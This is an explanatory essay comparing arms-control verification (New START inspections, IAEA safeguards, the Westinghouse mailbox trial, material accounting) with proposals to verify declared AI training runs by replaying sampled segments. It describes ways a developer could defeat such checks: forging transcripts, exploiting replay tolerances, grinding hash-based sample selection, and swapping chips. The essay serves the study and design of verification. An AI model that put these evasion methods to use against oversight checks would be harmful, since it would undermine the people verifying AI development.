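# Arms-control precedents for checking declared AI training runs by sampled inspection

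## Declare, then sample: the treaty pattern and the AI proposals that borrow it

Arms-control treaties that allow on-site inspection have mostly checked compliance in the same way. Each party declares the items, sites or activities that the agreement covers, and an inspector then checks part of that declaration. Researchers who work on possible international agreements about artificial intelligence have borrowed this arrangement. In their proposals, a developer declares its large training runs, which are the weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialised chips that produce a new AI model. An inspector then re-runs short, randomly chosen stretches of those runs to see whether the declaration is true.

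Inspectors check only part of a declaration because a full check would cost too much, and because no state wants foreign officials at every base every day. A partial check is still useful if the inspected party must report everything before it learns what the inspector will look at. As in a tax audit, each false entry then adds to the risk of being caught, so a modest number of visits can keep a long declaration fairly honest, including the pages that no inspector tests.

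However, a party can easily defeat this check if it can amend its declaration after hearing the inspector's choice, since it will correct that one entry, or if it can guess the choice and cheat somewhere else. Even a few days between the choice and the visit may be enough to move a missile or rewrite a file. A party can also refuse the check, so refusal has to have consequences. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed design for checking AI training (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022), treats refusal as an indication of guilt, as financial auditors do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation, whatever the inspector might have found.

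Even where all of this holds, sampling tests only a declaration's correctness (whether what the party declared is true), not its completeness (whether the party declared everything it should have). An item the party left out cannot come up in a sample drawn from the list, so regimes have needed other tools for undeclared sites.

### The regimes in outline

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state keeps records of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the agency, whose inspectors count and measure the material and compare the results with the records. Their benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the smallest amount of material with which a state might be able to make a bomb.

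The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons and covers civilian industry as well as armies. Its members declare their weapons stocks, former weapons factories, and the commercial plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites. Any member that suspects a violation may also demand an inspection on another member's territory.

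Washington and Moscow used a different system for their missiles, in which each side inspected the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and lasted until 2019. START I, signed in 1991, cut long-range nuclear forces. New START, signed in 2010, set lower limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads on each side. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Under all three treaties, the parties exchanged lists of missiles and bases, then sent teams to check the lists on site.

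The talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958 and are useful mainly for their negotiating record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year each would accept, and their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests or provide for inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, though its worldwide network of sensors already operates.

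### Checking a civilian programme, checking a rival

People who draw on this history for AI tend to treat it as one body of experience. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), the nuclear-policy analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon object that it contains two quite different activities and that AI writers "flow freely between both". IAEA safeguards apply within a state. They are meant to show that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian, by detecting in good time any diversion of significant quantities of material. Arms-control verification takes place between states that have agreed on a restriction, such as a ceiling on missiles or a ban on tests, and each wants to judge whether the other's behaviour is consistent with it. This verification has no general form and can be extremely intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or wholly remote, as with the test-ban sensors.

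The distinction matters for AI because the proposals draw on both kinds of precedent. Shavit opens with a comparison to safeguards. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a forbidden one, so an inspector must look at how the owner used the equipment. But as evidence that a great power would tolerate random checks, Shavit cites Russia, which let American inspectors examine its missiles under the START treaties in exchange for the same certainty about American ones. An agreement between the United States and China would look more like the second case, because each would be a rival able to withhold its cooperation if the other stopped, rather than a client state of an inspectorate.

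Panda and McKeon's distinction differs from the one Shavit draws between domestic and international oversight. In domestic oversight, a government checks its own companies and can fine them, prosecute them or order them to keep records. The IAEA also works inside states, but it checks what a government has promised other governments and cannot prosecute anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention is also hard to classify, since the OPCW has inspected both military stockpiles and ordinary chemical plants.

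Panda and McKeon also argue that, although available technology has limited nuclear verification, the main obstacles to robust verification have been political, both domestic and international. They expect the same for AI. Shavit conceded something similar in 2023, writing that the history of arms control suggests the most stringent checks may be of limited use because they make states less likely to comply at all.

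### How an inspector would replay a training run

The AI models at issue consist largely of weights, billions of numbers that determine a model's output. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly over many steps, using a new batch of data at each step. Large models have too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion, called a shard.

AI papers call the inspected party the Prover and the inspector the Verifier. Shavit assumes a Prover that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The rules might limit the total computation in a run, exclude certain training data, such as text that contains code for cyberattacks, or cap the finished model's scores in agreed tests. The Verifier can't see any of this from outside the building, so it needs a trustworthy history of the run, which Shavit's design supplies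 in stages.

Shavit's scheme starts with each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. At random moments, the firmware briefly halts the work and copies the shard of the model's weights then in memory to the developer's storage. It also computes a hash of the shard, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would yield. It either stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot. Shavit's calculations assume that each chip logs one snapshot about every ten days.

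The developer keeps a training transcript, a stored record of the run consisting of the code and settings, the data in the order training used them, and checkpoints (saved copies of all the weights). At first, the developer hands over only a commitment to the transcript, made of hashes that fix the record without revealing it. The developer must be able to point to a committed transcript that accounts for each snapshot on an inspected chip.

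Shavit thought it likely, but did not prove, that a developer would find it very difficult to give a false account of a training run, because a shard of the model's weights has so many possible values. Even with every weight rounded to a single bit, a shard could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values, and a real run arrives at one that its settings and data almost fully determine. To give a false account, the developer would have to find another plausible training history that ends at the same value.

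Next, the inspector samples at two levels. It first draws chips from an ownership register. For each chip, it confirms the serial number, reads the logged hashes and checks for physical tampering, either in the data centre or at a neutral site to which the developer has shipped the chip. Shavit estimates that an inspectorate about the size of the IAEA's could cover the largest runs worldwide. The inspector then draws segments of the matching transcripts and has them replayed.

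A full replay would settle more, but it would cost as much computation as the original run. The idea of replaying segments comes from Proof-of-Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that a model was their own. The inspector takes a declared checkpoint W_i and continues the training from there through the declared batches of data for the next k steps. The result is a new checkpoint, W′_{i+k}. The developer's own checkpoint for that step, W_{i+k}, passes if

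‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖₂ < ε

or in words, if the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights is smaller than a tolerance ε. To ask for exact equality would be to ask too much. Chips introduce small errors, for example through the order in which they add up rounded numbers, and two honest repetitions of the same steps drift slowly apart. This is a second reason to replay short segments, since each starts afresh from a saved state and the drift has only k steps in which to build up.

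The tolerance thus has to reflect the noise and the length of the segment. If the parties set it too low, honest developers will fail the test and trigger false alarms. If they set it too high, a dishonest developer has room to alter the data or the settings and still pass. In this respect, replaying a training run is more like weighing plutonium, which also requires a tolerance for measurement error, than like counting missiles.

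The replay takes place on a trusted cluster, a small set of isolated computers that both sides trust, so that the inspector learns the verdict without seeing the developer's data. The developer gives the cluster the real transcript, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes from the commitment before the replay begins. Afterward, the cluster can run any other programs the rules require, such as a search of the training data or a test of the final model.

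### The missing proof

Shavit presented all this as problems whose solution would make such a system possible, and the replay test was the most serious. Other researchers had already published attacks that fooled the original Proof-of-Learning check. Arms control is an even harder setting, because a state that has secretly broken a training rule has the true training record and can adapt it, while the forger in the ownership dispute has the finished model but not its training record. The state may also be willing to use more computation on the forgery than it used on the training.

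Shavit therefore defined a harder target, called Proof-of-Training-Transcript, with three conditions. The protocol must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. The check must take the inspector no more than computing time J. And no forging method that runs in less than time F may produce a false transcript that passes with probability above 1 − δ₂. A transcript counts as false if its data or settings differ from the real ones by more than a stated amount. The last condition guarantees only that a forgery made in less than time F fails with probability at least δ₂, so the inspector would want δ₂ to be large, whereas δ₁ should be close to zero. Shavit had no protocol that provably met the definition and left the search for one to later work.

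Shavit instead suggested measures that would make forgery harder without ruling it out. The developer has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the inspector will apply, so inspectors could build up a stock of secret tests, as the IAEA does with some of its detection methods. The rules could also require every run to start from weights generated by a known procedure from a short seed. That would stop a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the last ended. A stronger measure is to have the developer commit to its settings and data before training starts, when nobody can yet know what weights a chip will log. But this does not obviously work for forms of reinforcement learning in which the model generates data during training by attempting tasks, and developers rely on such training far more now than in 2023.

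Replay also could not cover every chip. The same chips run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell such jobs from AI training. Some chips would have to be exempt, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer agreed to have monitored.

Baker and colleagues (2025) describe more of how such verification could work, but do not prove that it would. They divide the task into verifying that declared uses of computing power are what the developer says they are, and verifying that there are no large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. For both parts together, they describe six layers of evidence, each meant to be largely independent of the rest: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national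 intelligence. Replay, in which a trusted set of computers would reproduce samples of the declared work, belongs mainly with the sensors. Compute accounting would then check that all the declared work adds up to the total that the sensors indicate.

Shavit's 2023 design relies on firmware inside the chip, so it also relies on the company that made the chip and on the chip's resistance to tampering by an owner with unlimited physical access. Sensors and taps, by contrast, are separate devices that both rivals could examine, and engineers could fit some versions to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues also outline ways to control the random variation between repeated runs of a finished model, which would help inspectors check how a developer uses a model after training.

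The central difficulty had not changed much by 2025 since Shavit's work. Baker and colleagues list several open research problems, including how to detect code and data made to deceive a partial replay and how to build trusted clusters. They expect that a determined state could get around both the chip-based and the sensor-based layers until there is substantial progress on such problems. The layers that rely on people could come into use much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. Panda and McKeon's contribution, in September 2026, was diplomatic. They urge technical preparation even while an agreement seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts.

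### Two meanings of "challenge"

The word "challenge" can cause confusion when the two literatures meet. In cryptography, a challenge is a query that the checking party picks at random and the other party must answer correctly. It implies no suspicion; a bank card answers one every time its owner pays. An inspector who names segment 4,107 of a declared run and asks for its replay is issuing a challenge in this sense.

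In arms control, a party demands a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation, possibly at an undeclared site. The demand amounts to an accusation, and states treat it as a serious step. A reader who knows the Chemical Weapons Convention could easily take the "random challenges" in the AI proposals to mean a stream of accusations, and a computer scientist reading the convention might suppose that challenge inspections are frequent.

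Replay sampling is much closer to a routine inspection than to a challenge inspection. A routine inspection checks a declared site or item and requires no suspicion. In replay sampling, the developer has already declared the run, the segment is chosen at random, and an honest developer should expect the request. The nearest AI equivalent of a challenge inspection would be a demand to enter an undeclared data centre. Shavit's chip sampling could be part of either kind of inspection, since the inspector may audit a given owner out of "specific suspicions or routine due diligence". A government would hardly regard these two kinds of audit as equivalent, even though the sampling method is the same.

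### Where matters stood in late 2026

No international agreement requires anyone to declare training runs to a foreign inspector, let alone to replay them. However, the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that on 26 September both sides announced a channel for AI-related incidents and another round of dialogue in November, and committed to speeding up work on crisis communications between their militaries.

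The White House fact sheet on the agreement does not say what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The fact sheet reports that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's English-language announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Missile negotiators spent months working out what counted as a missile, and these two texts do not yet use the same name for the technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which seems to leave little room for an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA.

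In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as a place to share testing methods, with a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

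None of these steps follows the treaty pattern of declaring and then sampling. With an incident channel, each government decides what to tell the other and when. It files no list beforehand, and the other government gains no right to pick an entry and inspect it. The Shenzhen understanding is a promise about conduct, with no declarations for an inspector to sample. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the remaining business appeared to be import duty cuts and the fate of a tariff truce, according to AsiaOne.

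## Data exchanges and short-notice inspections

New START had every part of the treaty pattern, which Washington and Moscow took almost forty years to reach. Their agreements of the 1970s relied entirely on "national technical means", the diplomats' term for satellites and other intelligence, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). The INF Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspections, and START I added a 74-page protocol on how to carry them out. START I inspectors could confirm only that a missile carried no more warheads than the maximum for its type, as the Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *Verification of New START*. New START inspectors checked the actual number on the missile, so each missile needed its own truthful entry in the declared data.

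### What each side declared

Under New START, each side sent the other updated figures on its long-range forces within 30 days after the end of each six-month period. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists the warhead figures each update had to contain: the total that counted towards the limit of 1,550, the totals on land-based and submarine-based missiles, and the number at each missile or submarine base open to inspection. Each re-entry vehicle (the cone that shields a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere) on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, as did each deployed bomber, however many bombs it could carry.

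Missiles move a lot in six months, so the parties also had to notify each other when a missile, launcher or bomber changed its location or status. If a crew moved a missile from its silo to storage, the missile's warheads were no longer counted, and the other side updated its copy of the database. The notifications went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in the two capitals.

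Unique identifiers tied these messages to particular objects. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* (2010), each side used its own technology to mark every missile and bomber with a permanent identifier, and reported all the identifiers to the other side. Crews repeated a missile's identifier on its canister and, once they had deployed it, on or near the launcher, where inspectors could read it. This made it hard to show inspectors the same missile at two bases. Inspectors also had a chance of noticing a missile that the inspected side had not reported, because its identifier would be missing from the database. A visit to a declared base could therefore partly check whether the declared list was complete, as well as whether it was correct.

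According to official American figures, the two sides had exchanged 25,449 notifications and carried out 328 inspections by 1 February 2023. That is nearly six notifications a day over twelve years, and about 78 for every inspection. All the inspections took place in the treaty's first nine years, because the pandemic halted them in spring 2020 and they never resumed. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* therefore already reported 328 inspections in 2021. Russia stopped sending notifications on 28 February 2023, the day it notified Washington that it was suspending the treaty, and the United States began withholding its own that June, so the final number of notifications cannot be much higher.

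The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) says that the data exchanges gave each side a very detailed picture of the other's forces, and that the inspections allowed each side to confirm that the data were valid.

### From the airport to the missile

The inspecting side announced its visit at least 32 hours before its team landed. The hosts knew which airport the team would arrive at, but not which base it would visit. Within four hours of landing, the team leader gave the escorts a written notice naming the site and the type of inspection. The hosts then had an hour to freeze movement at that site, and 24 hours to bring the team there.

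The freeze, which the treaty called "pre-inspection restrictions", applied to missiles, launchers and any container or vehicle large enough to hide one. These had to stay inside the boundary shown on the site diagram. The parties had exchanged these diagrams in advance, drawn to scale and with every road and rail entrance marked, so there was little room to dispute where a site ended. The one exception was at bases made up of separate areas joined by roads. The roads were not part of the inspection site, so the freeze did not apply to a missile canister already travelling on one of them until it arrived.

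At the base, the hosts briefed the team. They gave the team a new diagram if they had added or removed any relevant buildings, and they stated the number of re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile then present. The inspectors chose one missile to inspect only after hearing those numbers.

If the inspection was at a silo, the inspectors had to make sure that the hosts had taken them to the right one. The hosts supplied the satellite-navigation receivers and decided whether to use the American GPS or Russia's GLONASS. To guard against doctored receivers, the annex allowed the inspectors to test them near the airport at two reference points, one chosen by an escort and the other by an inspector. At the silo, a reading counted as a match if it was within 12 seconds of arc (about 370 metres) of the declared position.

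The hosts then exposed the front of the missile, with the warheads covered, and the inspectors counted them. If the hosts said an object there was not a nuclear warhead, they could show this with a neutron detector. The inspectors compared their count with the number from the briefing. They also read the identifiers of the chosen missile and of every undeployed missile that was on the site when the freeze began. Anything that remained unclear went into a written report, with photographs that the hosts took and both sides signed.

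The hosts gave their missile-by-missile figures after they knew which base the inspectors had picked, but their earlier declaration made it hard to lie in general and then tell the truth at that one base. Suppose that a country declared 240 warheads on the 60 missiles at a base in March, when the real number was 300. If the inspectors name that base in May, the commander can give the true figure for each missile, but the figures will add up to 300 and contradict the March declaration. The commander can claim that crews have loaded 60 more warheads since then, but that claim will soon stop being believable if the same thing happens at base after base. Otherwise, the commander must give false figures that add up to 240 and hope that the inspectors choose a missile whose entry happens to be correct.

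The State Department credits this risk with deterring false declarations, which is plausible but hard to test. The period after the exchanges stopped provides better evidence of their value. For 2024, the department still concluded with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits by a large amount, but it could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence were apparently enough to rule out a large violation, but ruling out a small one required declarations and someone to check them.

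The longer record is good, though it contains few hard tests. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I and New START. For nuclear arms control as a whole, Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest verification systems, which detected all of them. This count excludes any attempts that nobody discovered.

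### Notice and surprise at nuclear plants

The IAEA has to check material that flows through factories. Its standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, came out of a committee that the agency's governing board set up after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force. Under the agreement, a state first reports all its nuclear material. It then reports any changes within 30 days of the end of the month they occurred in, and sends a material balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking.

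These deadlines are longer than those for New START's notifications, and the notice periods for inspections are also long. The agency must give a week's notice of most routine inspections, including those at reactors. The period drops to 24 hours for sealed stores and for plants other than reactors if they hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, which are closer to the material used in a bomb. The agreement also lets the agency make some routine inspections without notice, chosen by random sampling, as long as it takes account of the operator's work programme. The agreement describes this as a supplementary measure, so operators could still prepare for a normal inspection.

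That arrangement was hard to apply to centrifuge plants. They enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas through long chains of machines called cascades, and an owner who reconnects the cascades can produce material for bombs instead of reactors. To rule this out, inspectors have to see the cascade halls, which contain the industry's most valuable secrets. Between 1980 and 1983, the countries developing the technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, in talks called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls each year, and the operator had to let them in within two hours of the request. That gave the operator enough time to put away sensitive papers, but probably not enough to restore the pipework of a rebuilt cascade.

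Such visits were much less suited to catching a plant that enriched extra uranium to the usual low level and kept it off the books, because the cascades would look the same as always. In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) of Brookhaven National Laboratory still considered the agency's methods too weak to detect this with adequate probability. They wanted to combine surprise visits and cameras with daily declarations in a secure "mailbox", a method already in use at some fuel plants.

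### The mailbox and its trial in South Carolina

The mailbox deals with a weakness of scheduled inspections. If inspectors visit a fuel plant on known dates, the operator knows they will never measure material that arrives and leaves between visits. More visits would help, but they are expensive. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) traces the alternative to a 1983 suggestion by L. M. Brenner, which Gordon and Sanborn analysed the following year for a centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

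The operator enters each item in the mailbox soon after it arrives or comes off the production line, and cannot alter the entry afterwards. It keeps the item on site for an agreed number of days, called the residence time. Inspectors arrive unannounced on random days, read the entries, and measure a random sample of the items still there. Because the operator didn't know when it wrote the entries whether anyone would come to check them, finding that the sampled items match their entries also supports the entries for items that came and went between inspections.

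That inference holds only if every item could have been selected, the operator declared each item's contents before learning which ones the inspectors would check, and the operator does not alter a chosen item before it is measured. New START relied on the same logic. The hosts made their declarations before the inspectors chose, and the freeze kept missiles in place in the meantime. The treaty met the first condition least well, because a submarine at sea could not be selected that day.

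The Westinghouse fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, tried the system from March to August 1993. The mailbox was an ordinary desktop computer sealed in an aluminium box, with the keyboard locked inside and openings for a floppy disk and the cables. Every working day, the staff inserted a disk listing the "births", "changes", "deaths" and "shipments" of items, and the computer dated each entry itself. The staff listed a birth when a uranium cylinder arrived or when they completed a fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that goes into a reactor. They listed a death when they connected a cylinder to the process or packed an assembly. The plant also faxed the data to Vienna. Over the six months, the mailbox recorded about 2,700 transactions involving roughly 1,000 assemblies.

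IAEA inspectors made eight unannounced visits, each lasting two or three days. They unsealed the box, copied the new entries to a portable computer and worked out which items should still be there. They then drew a sample and put temporary seals on the chosen items. On average, they identified the assemblies to check about three hours after arriving. They made most of the measurements on later days, while the seals protected the items against substitution.

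The staff kept up with the declarations. For assemblies made after February, they made about 80 per cent of the entries one day after the event and another 15 per cent three days after, usually because of a weekend. Only about ten assemblies were first declared on the day they were packed, when it was almost too late to check them.

Keeping the assemblies available for inspection proved harder. The planned residence time was seven days until June and four days in July and August, but the plant had to supply its customers and did not treat these times as minimums. About 40 per cent of the assemblies packed during the trial had stayed for seven days or less, and about 20 per cent for four days or less. On an average visit, the mailbox listed 160 assemblies in stock, of which 24 were still within the planned period. The inspectors checked about three of these with gamma rays and measured about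 two more exactly with a neutron detector. Over eight visits, they checked at most about 40 of some 1,000 assemblies.

The inspectors also found discrepancies between the mailbox, the plant's own lists and the items on the floor, even though the operator had nothing to hide. The plant kept working during the inspections, some items were hard to reach, the software had limitations, and the data contained errors. The inspectors had to go through source documents and question the staff to understand what had happened.

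Fishbone and colleagues concluded that both the surprise visits and the mailbox were feasible and practical at a large plant. The trial tested procedure at a cooperative company, and nobody hid a cylinder to see whether the inspectors would notice, so it did not measure how often they would catch a cheat. However, the probability of detection for a given frequency of visits can be calculated from the residence times. Fishbone and colleagues argue that even if that probability is small, random visits are considerably more effective than the same number of scheduled visits with gaps between them.

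### From the mailbox to the training transcript

In training, the developer's commitment to its transcript takes the place of the mailbox. The developer can arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets it prove that one segment belongs to the transcript without revealing the rest. It hashes each segment, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, which it gives to the inspector. For a run of 10,000 segments, the developer can later prove that segment 2,107 belongs to the committed record by producing that segment and about 14 hashes.

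Surprise then matters much less than it did at a missile base, because the developer cannot improve its answer even if it knows the request is coming. An inspector can also choose a segment of a training run to check months or a year after it took place, when a new suspicion has arisen or a better test has become available, whereas missile inspectors could count only the warheads that were on a missile when they visited.

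The delay that matters is the one before the commitment, because it gives a developer time to prepare a false history. At Westinghouse, most entries were a day old when they reached the mailbox. A developer that files one commitment at the end of a three-month run has three months to prepare, and daily commitments would leave it much less time. It could still compute a false run alongside the real one and file hashes of the false run each evening, so the hashes it files must also match something it doesn't control. In Shavit's design, they must match snapshots that the chips log at random moments.

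Shavit's stronger safeguard, committing to the data before training starts, is not available for much of reinforcement learning, because the training data are the model's own attempts at tasks and cannot be hashed before the model makes them. The developer can still commit in advance to the tasks, the grading program, the initial weights and the random seeds, and then add the attempts as they appear. Fuel plants work the same way, since an operator cannot declare an assembly before it exists. The mailbox only requires each entry to be made before inspectors select what to check.

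Replaying such a segment verifies only part of it. If the trusted cluster reuses the recorded attempts, the replay confirms that the weights followed from them, but not that the model produced them. Checking that the model produced them requires running it on the tasks again, and tiny rounding differences can change a word early in an answer and then all the text after it. An inspector would therefore need a statistical test of whether the recorded attempts are plausible for that model, and a developer could exploit whatever tolerance the test allows.

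### Keeping the evidence

Replaying a segment of training requires the checkpoint, or saved state, from which the segment starts, so deleting a checkpoint has the same effect as shipping a fuel assembly before anyone can measure it. The checkpoint must include both the weights and the running averages that common training methods keep for each weight, because the replay cannot continue correctly without them. At about 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights is 12 terabytes. A developer that saves one every hour for 90 days has to keep about 26 petabytes until the inspector releases the checkpoints.

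The developer could save checkpoints less often, but each replay would then take longer. Suppose the run used 50,000 chips and the trusted cluster has 500 of the same kind. With hourly checkpoints, replaying one segment takes the cluster 100 hours, or about four days. With daily checkpoints it takes 100 days, and rounding errors have more time to grow. An agreement would therefore have to set the checkpoint interval as well as the storage period. It would also have to require the developer to keep the original software and access to suitable chips, since a different generation of chips may round numbers differently.

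The Westinghouse trial suggests that promises about storage need some enforcement. The plant released assemblies early because it had work to do, and a developer short of disk space will be tempted to delete checkpoints early. A developer that broke the rules would delete the checkpoints from those days if it could do so without consequence. Inspectors would probably have to count a missing checkpoint in the sample as a failed check, perhaps with an allowance for a few real disk failures.

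### Drawing the segment

New START inspectors could choose any missile at the base, for any reason. The same freedom would let an inspector of training runs follow up a tip. But people choose in patterns that an opponent can learn, and a plan made in advance can leak, which is why the IAEA took great care to keep the dates of the Westinghouse visits secret. The developer may also suspect that the inspector is choosing the segments most worth stealing. Most importantly, conclusions about the whole run require a random sample, so the inspector would have to keep segments chosen on suspicion separate from that sample.

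A draw that both sides control avoids most of this. After the developer has committed to its transcript, each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of segments determines which segment is checked. With 10,000 segments and the numbers 3,861 and 8,246, the sum is 12,107 and the draw falls on segment 2,107. If either side chose its number at random, the other cannot steer the result. In practice, the numbers would have to be much longer, around 80 digits, since anyone could recover a four-digit number from its hash by trying all the possibilities. Whoever reveals last can still see the result first and refuse to continue, so the agreement would have to treat refusal as a violation.

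The parties could instead use a public source of randomness, such as a service that publishes an unpredictable number every minute. They would agree in advance to use the number published at a set time after the commitment. This is simpler, but neither government is likely to trust a service run by the other, so some services combine contributions from many independent organisations.

Calculating the segments from the commitment itself, instead of drawing them, would break the rule that the declaration must come before the selection, even though a hash looks random. The developer could work out which segments of a false transcript would be inspected, change an irrelevant detail, hash it again, and repeat until the selection missed everything false. If a tenth of the segments are false and the inspector checks 30, a false transcript escapes detection about 4 per cent of the time. A developer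 who can retry would need only about 24 attempts on average, and each takes little longer than recalculating a few hashes.

### Surprise visits for chips

Inspectors can't wait months to check the chips themselves, because an owner with enough warning could replace an altered chip with an untouched one. Shavit's chip inspections therefore need much of what New START had, including a register of sites and identifiers, notifications when chips move, short notice, and a freeze. Baker considers disclosing data-centre locations a manageable demand, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

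The timetable would carry over less well. Inspectors could arrive up to a day after a base was named, and until then the hosts were alone at the site. A long-range missile is more than ten metres long and needs special vehicles, so a satellite has some chance of seeing it leave. The treaty's rules also relied on size. A party that wanted to remove a building from an inspection site had to make either the building or its vehicle entrances too small for a missile. But a chip fits in a rucksack and can be carried through any doorway in a data centre.

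The register would offer some protection, because removing a listed chip would leave a gap that the owner could hide only with a clean chip of the same identity. A serial number printed on the casing would be easy to copy, so a better identifier would be a secret key inside the chip, which the chip can use to answer queries without revealing it. The key would be much harder to copy, but the inspector would have to trust whoever installed it.

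An agreement could also shorten the time between notice and access. The two-hour rule for centrifuge halls is a closer model than New START's 24 hours, but it requires inspectors to live nearby or already be at the gate. If they have to fly in, seals and cameras could secure the racks until they arrive. The IAEA already uses both to safeguard nuclear plants. If the chosen chips have to go to a neutral laboratory, inspectors can seal them as soon as they draw the sample, following the routine at Westinghouse.

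## Nuclear material accounting and compute accounting

An inspector can read the serial number on a missile or put a seal on a fuel assembly, but much of the world's nuclear material does not come in countable pieces. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, which moves through the plant as a liquid and usually leaves it as a powder. Inspectors there have to compare how much plutonium went in with how much came out and how much remains. Compute accounting similarly compares the computation a data centre's chips performed with the computation its owner declared. In both methods, measurement errors limit how small a violation an inspector can find.

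### The material balance

A nuclear operator first divides its plant into material balance areas. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the operator must be able to determine how much material is in every transfer into or out of an area and, when necessary, how much is inside it. A state may ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can check what enters and leaves without studying the step itself.

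At the end of each balance period, the operator measures everything in the area and calculates the material unaccounted for, usually shortened to MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 585 kg at the end. Its MUF is 15 kg. (A reactor needs further terms, because it creates plutonium and uses up uranium.)

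Even an honest plant almost never gets zero. Every term in the equation comes from scales, volume gauges and laboratory analyses, all of which have errors, and MUF can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. The inspector therefore compares MUF with its own standard deviation, σ_MUF. If the errors in the four terms are independent, it follows from

σ²_MUF = σ²_opening + σ²_receipts + σ²_shipments + σ²_closing

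An operator that measures 8,000 kg of receipts and 8,000 kg of shipments to within 0.7 per cent has an error of 56 kg on each. Together, these errors give an uncertainty in material unaccounted for (σ_MUF) of about 79 kg, even if the stocktaking is perfect. According to the IAEA safeguards glossary (2022), the operator, the national authority and the IAEA all test MUF against this uncertainty. A MUF of 15 kg would easily pass this test.

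### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

Fifteen kilograms of plutonium is almost enough for two bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's benchmark. The agency's safeguards glossary sets this benchmark, called a significant quantity, for each material and estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
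|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide and similar compounds; 1–3 months from used fuel |
| High-enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These quantities allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are not critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction. The figures for uranium cover only the isotope uranium-235. Reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent contains 75 kg of uranium-235 in 1.5 tonnes of uranium, which a state would still have to enrich much further.

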